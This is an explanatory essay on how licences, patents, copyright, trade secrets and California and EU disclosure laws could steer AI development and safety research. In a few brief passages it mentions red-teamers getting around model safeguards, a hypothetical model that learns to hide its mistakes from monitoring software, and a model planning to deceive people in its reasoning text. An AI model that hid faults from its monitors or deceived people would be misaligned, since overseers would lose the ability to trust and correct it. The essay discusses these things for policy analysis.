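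Copyleft licences let people use a work freely, as long as anything they build on it carries the same licence. Programmers have used them for decades to keep software open. In 2023, Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed in *Science* that AI developers use them to spread ethical rules. Schmit and Wagner explain the plan in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*.

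A developer would release a model or training data for free on certain conditions. Users might have to assess the risks of their product, label AI-generated video or report cases of bias. Anyone who built a new model from the old one would have to pass on the same conditions. Developers would also hand over their right to enforce the licence to a single body, which Schmit and Wagner compare to a patent troll, but a "troll for good". It could investigate breaches, fine offenders, reward whistleblowers and recall dangerous models.

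The central enforcer would make licences easier to enforce. A graduate student who releases a model has no money to sue a company that misuses it, and may never learn of the misuse. One body acting for thousands of developers could afford investigators and lawyers. It could also update the rules faster than a legislature, though a developer who built a product under the earlier terms might object.

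Schmit and Wagner leave open the hard questions of who would run the body and where it would be housed. A private organisation can sue over a broken licence, but it could fine people only under a law or a contract they had accepted. The body would also need to choose its targets better than ordinary patent assertion entities do. If fines funded it, it would be tempted, as those entities are, to pursue whoever had plenty of money.

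The scheme would also be hard to start. Undark's contributors expect companies outside the scheme to find it harder to survive as more developers join, because those companies would lose access to a growing stock of shared models and data. At first that stock would be small, so companies would lose almost nothing by refusing to join. The companies with the most capable models would be the last to feel pressure, because they train their own. But they do use public data and software, so a licence on a widely used data set would influence them more than a licence on a weaker model.

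### Behavioural-use licences

Many AI developers already release models under behavioural-use licences, without waiting for a central enforcer. These licences allow people to use a model only if they avoid a list of harmful uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued for them as a way to make ethical guidelines legally enforceable. Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma models and some models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have come with such terms.

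McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Almost 650,000 had a licence. Behavioural-use licences accounted for 12.1 percent and ordinary open-source licences for 61.5 percent. These must be shares of the licensed models, because 61.5 percent of 1.7 million would exceed the number with a licence. About 79,000 models therefore had behavioural conditions, fewer than one in twenty of those examined.

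McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, but they also cite their earlier finding that the share rose from almost nothing to more than 20 percent in the 18 months from mid-2022. If the two figures are comparable, the share has since fallen, even if the number of models has risen. A count of models is also a rough measure of adoption, because one popular model can have more users than thousands of abandoned ones.

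The lists of forbidden uses are fairly similar. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff et al., 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could make a licence by adding optional clauses to ten compulsory ones, and people used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. Clauses about disinformation were among the most popular. Users less often chose clauses about warfare, injury and death, the harms that someone interested in differential technological development would worry about most. They may not have thought a text generator could contribute to such harms.

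Enforcement has been very weak. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had tested these clauses in court and that tools for checking whether users obey them were "severely lacking". Software can detect whether a program contains a licensed model, but not whether the program's owner is using that model to write fraudulent emails. Someone who downloads a model can run it on a private computer, and the developer cannot take it back. McDuff and colleagues suggest marking models or their outputs so that investigators can trace them, and raise the possibility of training a model to perform badly at forbidden tasks. Such training may work better than a licence against criminals because it does not rely on them to honour a contract.

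Some of the licences may also have no property right behind them. A model consists largely of numbers set by an automated training process, and it is uncertain whether copyright protects them. Hollich (2026), in *Keeping the Internet Human*, explains that the US Copyright Office looks for human authorship case by case in works made with AI. If copyright does not cover a model's numbers, the licence may still be a valid contract with the person who downloaded it, but a third party who gets a copy from that person has not agreed to its terms.

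A user who dislikes the conditions can usually choose another model. Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi have released prominent models under licences without behavioural conditions. DeepSeek attached conditions to its V3 model but released its later R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Stability AI moved its image generator, Stable Diffusion, from a licence with behavioural conditions to an open licence and back. Supporters of open-source software object on principle to any restriction on what people may use a program for, so a developer who wants their approval has a reason to leave the conditions out.

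These licences probably have some effect on established companies. A hospital or bank will have a lawyer read the terms before it uses a model, and will not want to break them even if the chance of a lawsuit is small. Such companies were unlikely to make malware anyway, so the clauses may matter more for legal, profitable uses that the developer disapproves of but the companies might otherwise pursue.

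### Conditions that follow the training data

Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026), in *The case for contextual copyleft*, propose a different licence that would let programmers share code on the condition that any AI model trained on it is also open. According to The DropTimes' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*, the licence would treat such a model as a work derived from the code, and the developer would have to make the model's design and training data freely available.

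This would cover even companies that never use anyone else's model, since almost all of them train on public code. But if training on copied code is fair use under copyright law, a developer needs no licence and can ignore its conditions. American judges have so far disagreed about when training is fair use. Hollich, of the licensing organisation Creative Commons, advises that stricter licences may make a work less useful to other people "while doing little to prevent AI usage". A school that wants to adapt a textbook will follow the licence's terms, but a company that thinks it has a legal right to copy the book for training will ignore them.

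Openness also carries risks. Outside researchers could study an open model's training data for signs of dangerous capabilities, but people who want to build a similar model without safeguards could use the same data. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that open AI carries a higher risk of misuse than ordinary open software and say the licence would need separate regulation alongside it. A company with good reasons to keep a model closed could comply by leaving the licensed code out of its training data. If enough programmers adopted the licence, leaving out their code could slow progress on models that write software, though the licence's designers do not intend this.

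### Patenting dangerous methods in order to refuse licences

The forum post *Patent Trolling to Save the World* extends Newman and Rifkin's idea. An inventor worried about a technology would develop a dangerous method first, patent it and refuse to license it. A charity could buy such patents and sue infringers. The post's example is FlashAttention, a method that makes transformers run faster. If an activist had patented it and blocked its use, AI might have been less profitable, and fewer people might have worked on dangerous capabilities.

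Owning the patents would be fairly cheap. At the 2020 fees that Calvin and Leung list, a small organisation would have paid $6,300 to keep an American patent in force for its full term, or $630,000 for a hundred patents, plus the cost of getting them. Enforcing them is much more expensive. One commenter on the post thinks a campaigner would need hundreds of millions of dollars before AI companies took any notice. An ordinary patent assertion entity wants money, so it can often settle for less than the cost of a trial. A campaigner who wants the company to stop cannot settle on those terms and has to keep litigating.

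Even if the patent owner won, the court might not order the company to stop. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 ruling in eBay v. MercExchange, American judges no longer automatically order infringers to stop, and an owner that makes no products may get only money. The patent would then work like a tax on the method, which could slow its use a little but would not prevent it. The US government could also use the method without permission, as it can with any patent.

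The campaigner would first have to find out that someone was using the method, which is difficult when companies sell only remote access to their models. The post concedes that secretive laboratories could probably get away with using the method. The developers easiest to catch would be those who publish their research or release their models, so a successful campaign would give everyone a reason to publish less. Calvin and Leung make a similar point about ordinary patent litigation, where a published paper can be evidence of infringement.

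Engineers may also be able to change a method enough to avoid the patent. *Patents over 'technologies' related to how we treat, use, and modify*, an article about medical patents, notes that refusing a licence can push others to develop a workaround. A patent on a particular molecule may be hard to avoid, but there are often many ways to make a program run faster. A broader patent would be harder to avoid but easier to challenge in court as an abstract idea.

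The most serious problem is that patenting a method makes it public. Suppose a campaigner files a patent on a dangerous technique that other people would have discovered five years later. The patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. Companies that obey the patent have to wait until it expires after 20 years, 15 years longer than they otherwise would have. Everyone else, including companies in countries where the campaigner has no patent, gets the technique three and a half years early. If they are more dangerous than the companies that obey the patent, the campaigner has made things worse. And if nobody else would have found the technique for more than 20 years, everyone gets it sooner because of the patent.

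One commenter proposes filing patents on many speculative ideas without doing the research. This would avoid inventing anything dangerous, but a patent has to explain how to make the invention work. The former head of the patent office's biotechnology group told Weiss that examiners traditionally wanted strong proof of feasibility for applications as unusual as Newman's. Applicants are therefore unlikely to get a patent that could stop other developers without describing the idea in enough detail to help them.

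Another commenter fears that the threat of lawsuits would lead AI companies to build up patents, and so publish methods they now keep secret. Those patents would not deter a charity from suing, just as they don't deter patent assertion entities. But a company might publish or patent a method first to stop anyone else from claiming it. Someone who is apparently the post's author replied that this argument about secrets changed their mind about using the strategy against AI risk.

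Another concern in the post is that an exemption for research would protect universities. Calvin and Leung write that the European Union has such an exemption but the United States does not, so an American campaigner could in theory sue a university laboratory. Esvelt also relied on the lack of an American exemption, and his experience suggests that the bigger obstacle is persuading an owner to use its rights this way.

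Some readers compared the plan to making viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The post's defender replied that companies will make profitable inventions anyway, whereas that kind of virus research depends largely on grants. This distinction is reasonable for a method that several companies are close to finding. But the campaigner has to guess how close they are without seeing their secret work, and the strategy does the most harm when that guess is wrong.

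A blocking patent is more likely to work against a product that people can see. The post suggests that an animal lover could have patented the battery cages used on egg farms, which are hard to hide and easy to recognise. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a device or consumer app with a distinctive harmful feature. The patent owner could buy a copy, examine it and sue the seller. The published patent would also reveal little that people couldn't learn by taking the product apart.

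## Copyright and the data used to train AI

AI developers have rarely enforced patents against one another, but copyright owners have sued them many times. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports dozens of such suits in the United States. Copyright doesn't cover methods, so it can't stop anyone from building a particular kind of model, but it could slow AI development by making training data expensive.

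### Where the copying happens

A developer collects text by downloading web pages, buying files or scanning books, which puts copies on its own computers. Engineers remove duplicates and junk and save the result in a form software can process, which makes more copies. During training, the software loads a batch of text into memory, has the model predict each next piece, and adjusts the parameters to make the right answer more likely. The finished model consists of these parameters rather than a collection of texts, but it may have memorised passages that appeared often, and users can sometimes extract them. Chatbots that search the web also copy pages each time they answer a question.

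American judges decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" purpose, meaning one that does something new with the work instead of replacing it, counts strongly in the copier's favour.

A 2019 EU directive allows text and data mining under two exceptions. Article 4, the general exception, lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. Article 3 gives universities, other research organisations and institutions such as libraries a similar right for scientific research, and owners can't opt out of it.

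### American rulings on training

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training the Claude models on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were both fair use. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. The company settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A judge gave final approval in July 2026, according to AP (2026).

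Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta in Meta's favour, mainly because the authors who sued had argued their case badly. He thought training would often be illegal because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals, but the authors had offered no real evidence of this. Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well creates competition for authors.

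The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner, in a case about a much simpler system. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which have no copyright. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for the Westlaw database. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

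*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025) explains that the trial judge had also found that ROSS harmed the market for legal AI training data. That reasoning could apply well beyond legal search. Any developer that copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible licence fee, so if judges count the lost fee as harm, most developers will do badly on the market-harm factor of fair use. The appeals court stressed that ROSS's system was not generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

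The largest of those cases is the one The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Times and other publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works, and that in early November 2026 they were still waiting for a ruling on fair use. American law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each registered work, which would come to $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works. The real figure could be far lower, since a judge might treat a whole newspaper issue as one work.

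*Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department supports OpenAI. The department argued that a ruling against the company could "threaten national security" and help foreign adversaries. It also argued that a newspaper article informs a reader, whereas a model can write, translate and solve problems.

That argument is awkward for differential technological development. The more things a model can do, the less it resembles any single work it learned from, and the easier it is to call the training transformative. ROSS lost with a tool that could only return passages judges had already written, while Anthropic and Meta trained general-purpose models and won on whether the training was transformative. If the pattern holds, fair use will favour general systems over narrow ones, although narrow systems are usually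 less dangerous.

### European rulings

Like Company v Google, which a Hungarian publisher brought over the Gemini chatbot, is the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thinks the questions about training are hypothetical because nobody has shown that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. But he adds that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

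He is stricter about answers. In his view, a chatbot that fetches an article may infringe the publisher's rights if it got past a paywall, or if its answer reproduces the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed. The judges do not have to follow him and have not yet ruled. According to Rijo, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a similar position in the New York Times case, saying that training is probably fair use but copying fetched pages probably is not.

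Szpunar's approach partly assumes that publishers can negotiate. Schrepel (2026) objects in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that depends on Google for its readers may not feel free to refuse Google's chatbot.

German judges have gone further than Szpunar. In July 2026 a Munich court ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs, in a suit by the music licensing society GEMA. Suno had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to get the music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges also held that the model itself contains copies of songs it has memorised, and that they compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores music even though the copy is imperfect. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion about an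 image generator in Getty's suit against Stability AI.

Suno had copied the songs in the United States, so the Munich judges applied American fair use law to that part of the case and found that it gave Suno no defence. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno owes damages. Training a model outside Europe may therefore not protect a developer from European courts, at least if the developer sells its product in Europe.

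### How strong the brake is

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright settlement in American history. That is about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at about $7 billion. Meta's capital spending in 2025, much of it for AI, was about $72 billion, or roughly $1.5 billion every eight days.

The settlement is also a poor guide to the future cost of training, because Anthropic paid for having pirated the books. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have legally bought and scanned them instead. Developers that learn from the case will buy their books and continue training. If each book had cost $20 to buy and scan, the 482,000 books in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million.

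Mandatory licences would cost more. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins agreed to license participating books for three years of AI training at $5,000 each, split equally with the author. At that price, 482,000 books would cost about $800 million a year. OpenAI could have afforded that even in 2024, but it would have been a noticeable expense.

Higher data costs would cause only a short delay if other costs keep falling. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, of which $90 million is computing and $10 million is data, and a new rule doubles the price of data. The total returns to $100 million once the cost of computing falls to $80 million. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, computing costs would fall by the required $10 million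 in about six weeks. A court order to destroy a model would hurt a developer much more than a higher data price, but no court has yet issued one against a leading developer in the American copyright cases.

### Evidence that copyright moves investment

Copyright rulings can affect investment even when the sums at stake look modest, because investors dislike unpredictable damages. Josh Lerner and Greg Rafert studied one such ruling in *Lost in the Clouds* (2015). The American cable company Cablevision wanted to let customers record television programmes on its computers instead of on a box at home. Film and television companies sued, and in 2008 an appeals court ruled that Cablevision was not directly infringing their copyrights. The ruling made it legally safer to run any service that stores customers' files remotely.

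Lerner and Rafert compared venture capital investment in cloud computing in the United States and Europe, where French and German courts had been less favorable to similar recording services. Investment rose in the United States relative to Europe after the ruling. An earlier study, Lerner (2011), estimated the extra American investment at $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years.

Cloud computing was growing quickly at the time, led by American companies such as Amazon, so some of the gap might have opened without the ruling. The financial crisis also struck within weeks of the ruling and may have affected the two regions differently. Still, the finding is more relevant to AI than the evidence from patents, because it concerns investors deciding whether to back companies whose business depends on copying.

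In *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?* (2015), Christian Handke, Lucie Guibault and Joan-Josep Vallbé counted academic publications about data mining in countries with different copyright rules. Data mining made up a smaller share of all research where it required the copyright owner's express consent.

That comparison could mislead because countries differ in many ways besides copyright. But among the countries that required consent, those with a stronger rule of law had less data-mining research, which makes the comparison more convincing. There would be no obvious reason for this pattern if copyright were irrelevant. The pattern also means that the rule mainly discouraged people who obey the law.

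### What economic models leave out

Joshua Gans, an economist who later filed a brief supporting OpenAI, compares copyright rules for AI training in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In his model, copyright protection works well when an AI developer needs content from few enough owners to negotiate with them. For large models, negotiation costs too much. If a developer needs text from a million people and each contract costs $100 to negotiate, it spends $100 million before paying anyone, even if every owner would have accepted $5. Gans finds that copyright may then do more harm than good, depending on how much training hurts the owners and how much the model needs their work. He prefers a system like fair use, in which a court decides afterwards.

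*Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) models the effects of copyright rules over time. In the model, letting developers train on copyrighted work without paying benefits everyone when data is plentiful. When useful data is scarce, it can hurt creators and consumers, because unpaid creators produce less new work for later AI systems to learn from. A licence fee therefore need not slow AI in the long run, and could speed it up by paying for better data.

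These models compare the interests of creators, developers and consumers, and in them a better AI system is only a benefit. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities would also have to count the harm that a better system might do to everyone else. A rule that delays AI could then be worthwhile even if it reduced profits and creators' incomes, provided it delayed the dangerous capabilities.

### Whether dearer data slows the dangerous part

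Under copyright, the price of using a work to train AI depends on who owns it and how much they charge, which has little to do with whether a model could learn dangerous abilities from it. Novels, songs and newspapers have owners who sue, but someone teaching a model to break into computers would want program code and descriptions of known flaws, and programmers publish a great deal of both for anyone to reuse. Much scientific writing is also free to read and copy, and copyright never protects the facts in it.

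Deliberately filtering training data can limit a model's dangerous capabilities. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology before training a set of models. The models performed much worse on that subject, did about as well on others, and were hard to retrain on the removed material. A publisher of virology journals could in principle have a similar effect by refusing to license certain papers, but only if courts required developers to have a licence. Developers willing to filter their data can do so without such a requirement.

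High data prices also encourage developers to use less data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on new text. Developers can also have one model write training material for another. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. High prices for human writing might therefore push AI research further towards programming and the skills that hackers use.

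Licence fees would hurt small developers most. An $800 million bill would burden OpenAI, but almost no start-up could pay it. One argument for this outcome is that a government can watch five companies more easily than five hundred. But the five would include the companies closest to the most dangerous capabilities, and they would face less competition. Abu-Fadel reports that the Justice Department is worried about the sellers' side of the market, where it argues that fees for large archives would mostly go to large publishers.

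Developers could also move to countries with looser copyright rules. Japan has allowed copying for computer analysis since 2019, except where it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and Singapore adopted a broad exception in 2021. The Suno ruling makes moving less attractive for companies that sell to Europeans, but it would have little effect on a laboratory that trains models for its own government.

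### Legally safe data and hidden data

In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), the law professor Amanda Levendowski argues that copyright already affects what models learn. Developers who fear lawsuits choose data that is easy to get and unlikely to get them sued, which she calls "biased, low-friction data". Her best example is the collection of emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Regulators published the emails during their investigation, and researchers have used them ever since to teach software how people write. But the emails don't represent how people in general write, because they come from a single Texas company and many of the writers were executives, some of them criminals.

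Old books whose copyright has expired are unrepresentative, since most of their authors were white, well-off men. Wikipedia is free to copy, but men write most of it. Levendowski concludes that courts should treat training AI on copyrighted work as fair use, partly because this would let developers use more representative data.

Her argument fits the years when companies avoided copyrighted works better than the period since, when the largest developers copied them and accepted the risk of lawsuits. It still describes cautious organisations such as universities and hospitals, and it may apply more widely again as owners withdraw their work. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that in about a year, websites had put more than a quarter of the best-maintained sources in one widely used data set fully off limits to AI crawlers. The restrictions also affect academics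 who want to study AI but cannot afford licences.

Companies can also respond to legal risk by hiding what they copied. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found that uncertainty about copyright had led AI companies to share less information about their training data, which made it harder for outsiders to do safety research. A researcher needs to know what was in a model's training data to tell whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it. The Alice ruling similarly pushed small software companies towards secrecy.

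### Testing a model without permission

Copyright law might also obstruct safety research more directly. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, even if they copy nothing. Safety testers often try to get around a model's safeguards to see whether it will help with a weapon or reveal private information. If those safeguards count as access controls on copyrighted software, a tester could be breaking the law.

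Every three years the Library of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 on the Copyright Office's advice. It has long exempted good-faith research on computer security. In 2024 researchers asked for a further exemption to test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour that may not be a security flaw. The library refused on the advice of the office, which was not convinced that section 1201 was the obstacle. Typing a carefully worded prompt into a chatbot may not legally bypass anything, and the researchers mainly complained that companies closed their accounts.

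That reasoning seems largely right, though it leaves some researchers unsure of their position. An exemption would remove one legal risk, but a company could still close a tester's account or sue for breach of its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. This would solve more of the problem than a copyright exemption, but it depends on the companies agreeing. Congress could provide both the exemption and these protections by statute. The risk of helping criminals looks small, because the lack of an exemption is unlikely to deter someone who wants a model's help with a crime.

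### Free copying for safety research

Copyright would come closest to steering AI if it let safety researchers copy works for free and made commercial developers pay. The EU already has a similar rule, though it covers science in general. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works even if the owners object, while Article 4 requires companies to respect owners' opt-outs.

A German case shows how such a rule, though meant for research, can also benefit companies. LAION, a non-profit group, compiled a free list of billions of images with descriptions, which companies used to train image generators. A photographer sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures to check that it matched its description. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that the download counted as scientific research, even though companies could also use the resulting list. LAION published only links, so each company still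 had to download the images and find its own legal basis for doing so. If a research group published a trained model instead, companies could benefit from the group's free copying without copying the training data themselves.

The saving would also be small for the people it is meant to help. Suppose a university group spends $1 million on a project to detect deception in models, including $50,000 on licences. Free copying would cut its costs by 5 percent. Computing, salaries and access to the leading models would probably matter more. If a large developer with a licence bill of $800 million a year persuaded officials that a tenth of its training was safety research, it would save $80 million. The developer therefore has far more reason than the university group to hire lawyers to argue about the definition of safety research, just as drug companies had reason to divide common diseases into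 rare ones.

Charging a fee when a model is sold or used commercially would work better than judging the purpose of its training. Anyone could copy works for research without paying. Officials can check whether a company is selling a model much more easily than whether its engineers trained it for safety. The fee would also cover cases like LAION's, where data gathered for research ends up in commercial models, provided that whoever used the model commercially had to pay, even if someone else had trained it.

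Even then, the rule would charge developers based on whether they sell a product. A military laboratory building a cyberweapon would pay nothing, while a start-up selling a monitor that catches misbehaving AI agents would pay the full fee, unless lawmakers defined and exempted safety products. The United States has a more immediate obstacle. If training on lawfully acquired works is fair use, it requires no payment, and Congress would have to narrow fair use to create the commercial fee, contrary to the position the Justice Department has taken in court.

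## Trade secrets, safety disclosure and outside scrutiny of AI

Weaker patents pushed small software companies towards secrecy, and copyright suits have given AI developers a reason to hide their training data. The leading developers would probably keep most of their methods secret anyway, because customers who use a model remotely learn little about how it was made.

Patents suit AI companies badly, partly because the field moves fast. Patent offices normally publish an application after 18 months. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the computing needed for a given level of performance falls to about a fifth in that time, so a method may be obsolete before the office decides whether to grant the patent. Publication would also reveal the method to competitors, and their use of it would be hard to detect.

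OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, training data and training method. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted, because both lead to the same decision. Companies do care about protecting their technology from competitors. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that they are turning to trade secret lawsuits because competition for engineers is fierce and other intellectual property rights give AI little protection.

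### What competitors may copy

Trade secret law lets competitors discover a secret independently or by reverse engineering, but not by improper means. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, improper means include bribery and deception. A developer that works out a rival's training method from public papers and its own experiments owes the rival nothing, however much the rival spent developing the method.

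The law is less clear about distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. Distillation looks a lot like reverse engineering, since the developer buys a product and studies what it does. The answers are also hard to call secret when any customer can get them.

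OpenAI would have a better argument about how the answers were obtained. Its terms forbid customers to use the answers to build competing models, and a customer who opened accounts under false names could be accused of deception. An American appeals court accepted a similar argument in Compulife v. Newman (2020), where the defendants had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The judges held that taking so many quotes automatically might be improper, even though anyone could look up a single one.

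A ban on distillation could help safety, because distillation lets a developer copy many of a model's abilities without having to copy its safeguards. But safety researchers also send models large numbers of questions, so the ban would need an exception for them.

Secrets also leave with employees. If 500 people at a company know a method and a tenth of them leave each year, 50 people a year take it elsewhere. They can legally use their general skills in a new job but not their old employer's secrets, and it is hard to prove which they are using. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over employees who had left xAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

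### Does stronger protection lead to more invention?

In *Law and Innovation* (2017), Ivan Png examined whether stronger trade secret laws affect companies' research spending. American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in different years, and it strengthened the law more in some states than in others, so he could compare spending as protection changed. Stronger protection was associated with higher spending among large companies and in high-technology industries.

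Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, reached a less favourable result. They studied the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a judge stop someone from joining a competitor if the new job would unavoidably involve the old employer's secrets. Using a difference-in-differences method, they compared inventors in states where courts changed their position on the doctrine with inventors elsewhere. Innovation, as measured by patents, suffered where employers gained this power.

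Contigiani and colleagues' results fit better with the explanation that inventors had less reason to impress other employers. They did not find support for the more obvious explanation, that ideas spread less when people cannot change jobs. Part of the fall may reflect companies keeping inventions secret that they would once have patented, which would make the harm look larger than it was. The two studies can both be right, since one measures what companies spend and the other measures what their inventors patent.

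Png's result is the more worrying for differential technological development. The leading AI developers are large high-technology companies, and if they respond as the companies he studied did, stronger protection for their secrets would lead them to do more research, most of it probably on capabilities. Restricting job moves would slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it would also make it harder for safety researchers to leave employers they consider reckless. California, where many of the leading developers are based, bans most non-compete agreements, and its courts have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine.

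### How secrecy helps and harms safety

A company can slow the spread of a dangerous method by keeping it secret, but like a government secrecy order, this works only until somebody else finds the method. That may not take long in AI, where several well-funded companies are often looking for the same method.

Secrecy can do more harm when a company discovers a fault. Suppose five companies train their models in similar ways, and one spends $10 million to discover that its model has learned to hide mistakes from the software that monitors it. If it tells the others, they can check their own models at once. Otherwise, each may spend another $10 million finding the same fault, and customers will keep using four faulty models in the meantime. The company has some reason to share, because an accident at a rival could lead to regulation of the whole industry. But a warning may reveal how it trains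 its models, and it helps competitors fix theirs for free.

Developers share some safety information voluntarily. They publish many safety methods as research papers. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. That year OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results. This sharing is useful, but because it is voluntary, a company can stop when the results become embarrassing.

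Disclosure rules are hardest to set for material that is useful to both rivals and safety researchers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the raw text in which the model works through a problem, partly for competitive advantage, since rivals could have used the text to train their own models. Researchers might also notice in such text that a model is planning to deceive someone, but only OpenAI could monitor it. Publishing everything and hiding everything are both poor rules for such material, so lawmakers have to decide who may see it.

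### Redactions, whistleblowers and confidential files

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what they found.

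Companies may redact trade secrets from these safety disclosures. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official has to approve a redaction first. A company could therefore call an embarrassing test result a trade secret and withhold it unless someone objects.

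Companies must report incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public cannot get these reports through a records request. This confidentiality makes companies more willing to report candidly, but a rival whose system has the same fault may not learn of it until the office publishes its anonymised annual summary.

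Employees can reveal information that companies leave out of their disclosures. SB 53 protects staff who tell the authorities or someone senior in the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It covers only people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices such a danger may have to rely on general employment law. Federal trade secret law adds immunity for anyone who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity may not protect someone who reports a dangerous model, because the model may not break any law.

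The definition of catastrophic risk narrows this protection further, because it covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a suit filed in June 2026 by a man who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly warned about safety problems and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. No court has established that this happened, but if it did, SB 53 would be unlikely to cover the warnings about bias.

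The EU AI Act relies more on confidential access. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials must protect any trade secrets they receive. Developers must also publish a summary of the training content, and for the most capable models they must assess risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

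This arrangement is better than redaction in one respect, because a company cannot withhold evidence from the regulator on the grounds that it is commercially valuable. But outside researchers see little more than the public summary, so they can't easily tell whether officials have understood the evidence.

### xAI's challenge to California's data law

California also has a law on training data, AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary covering 12 topics, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The topics include the sources or owners of the data, the amount, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Developers must also explain whether and why they cleaned the data, so researchers could learn whether they removed text about dangerous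 biology. The law exempts AI used only for security and integrity, which slightly favours one kind of protective tool, but it also exempts military systems available only to the federal government.

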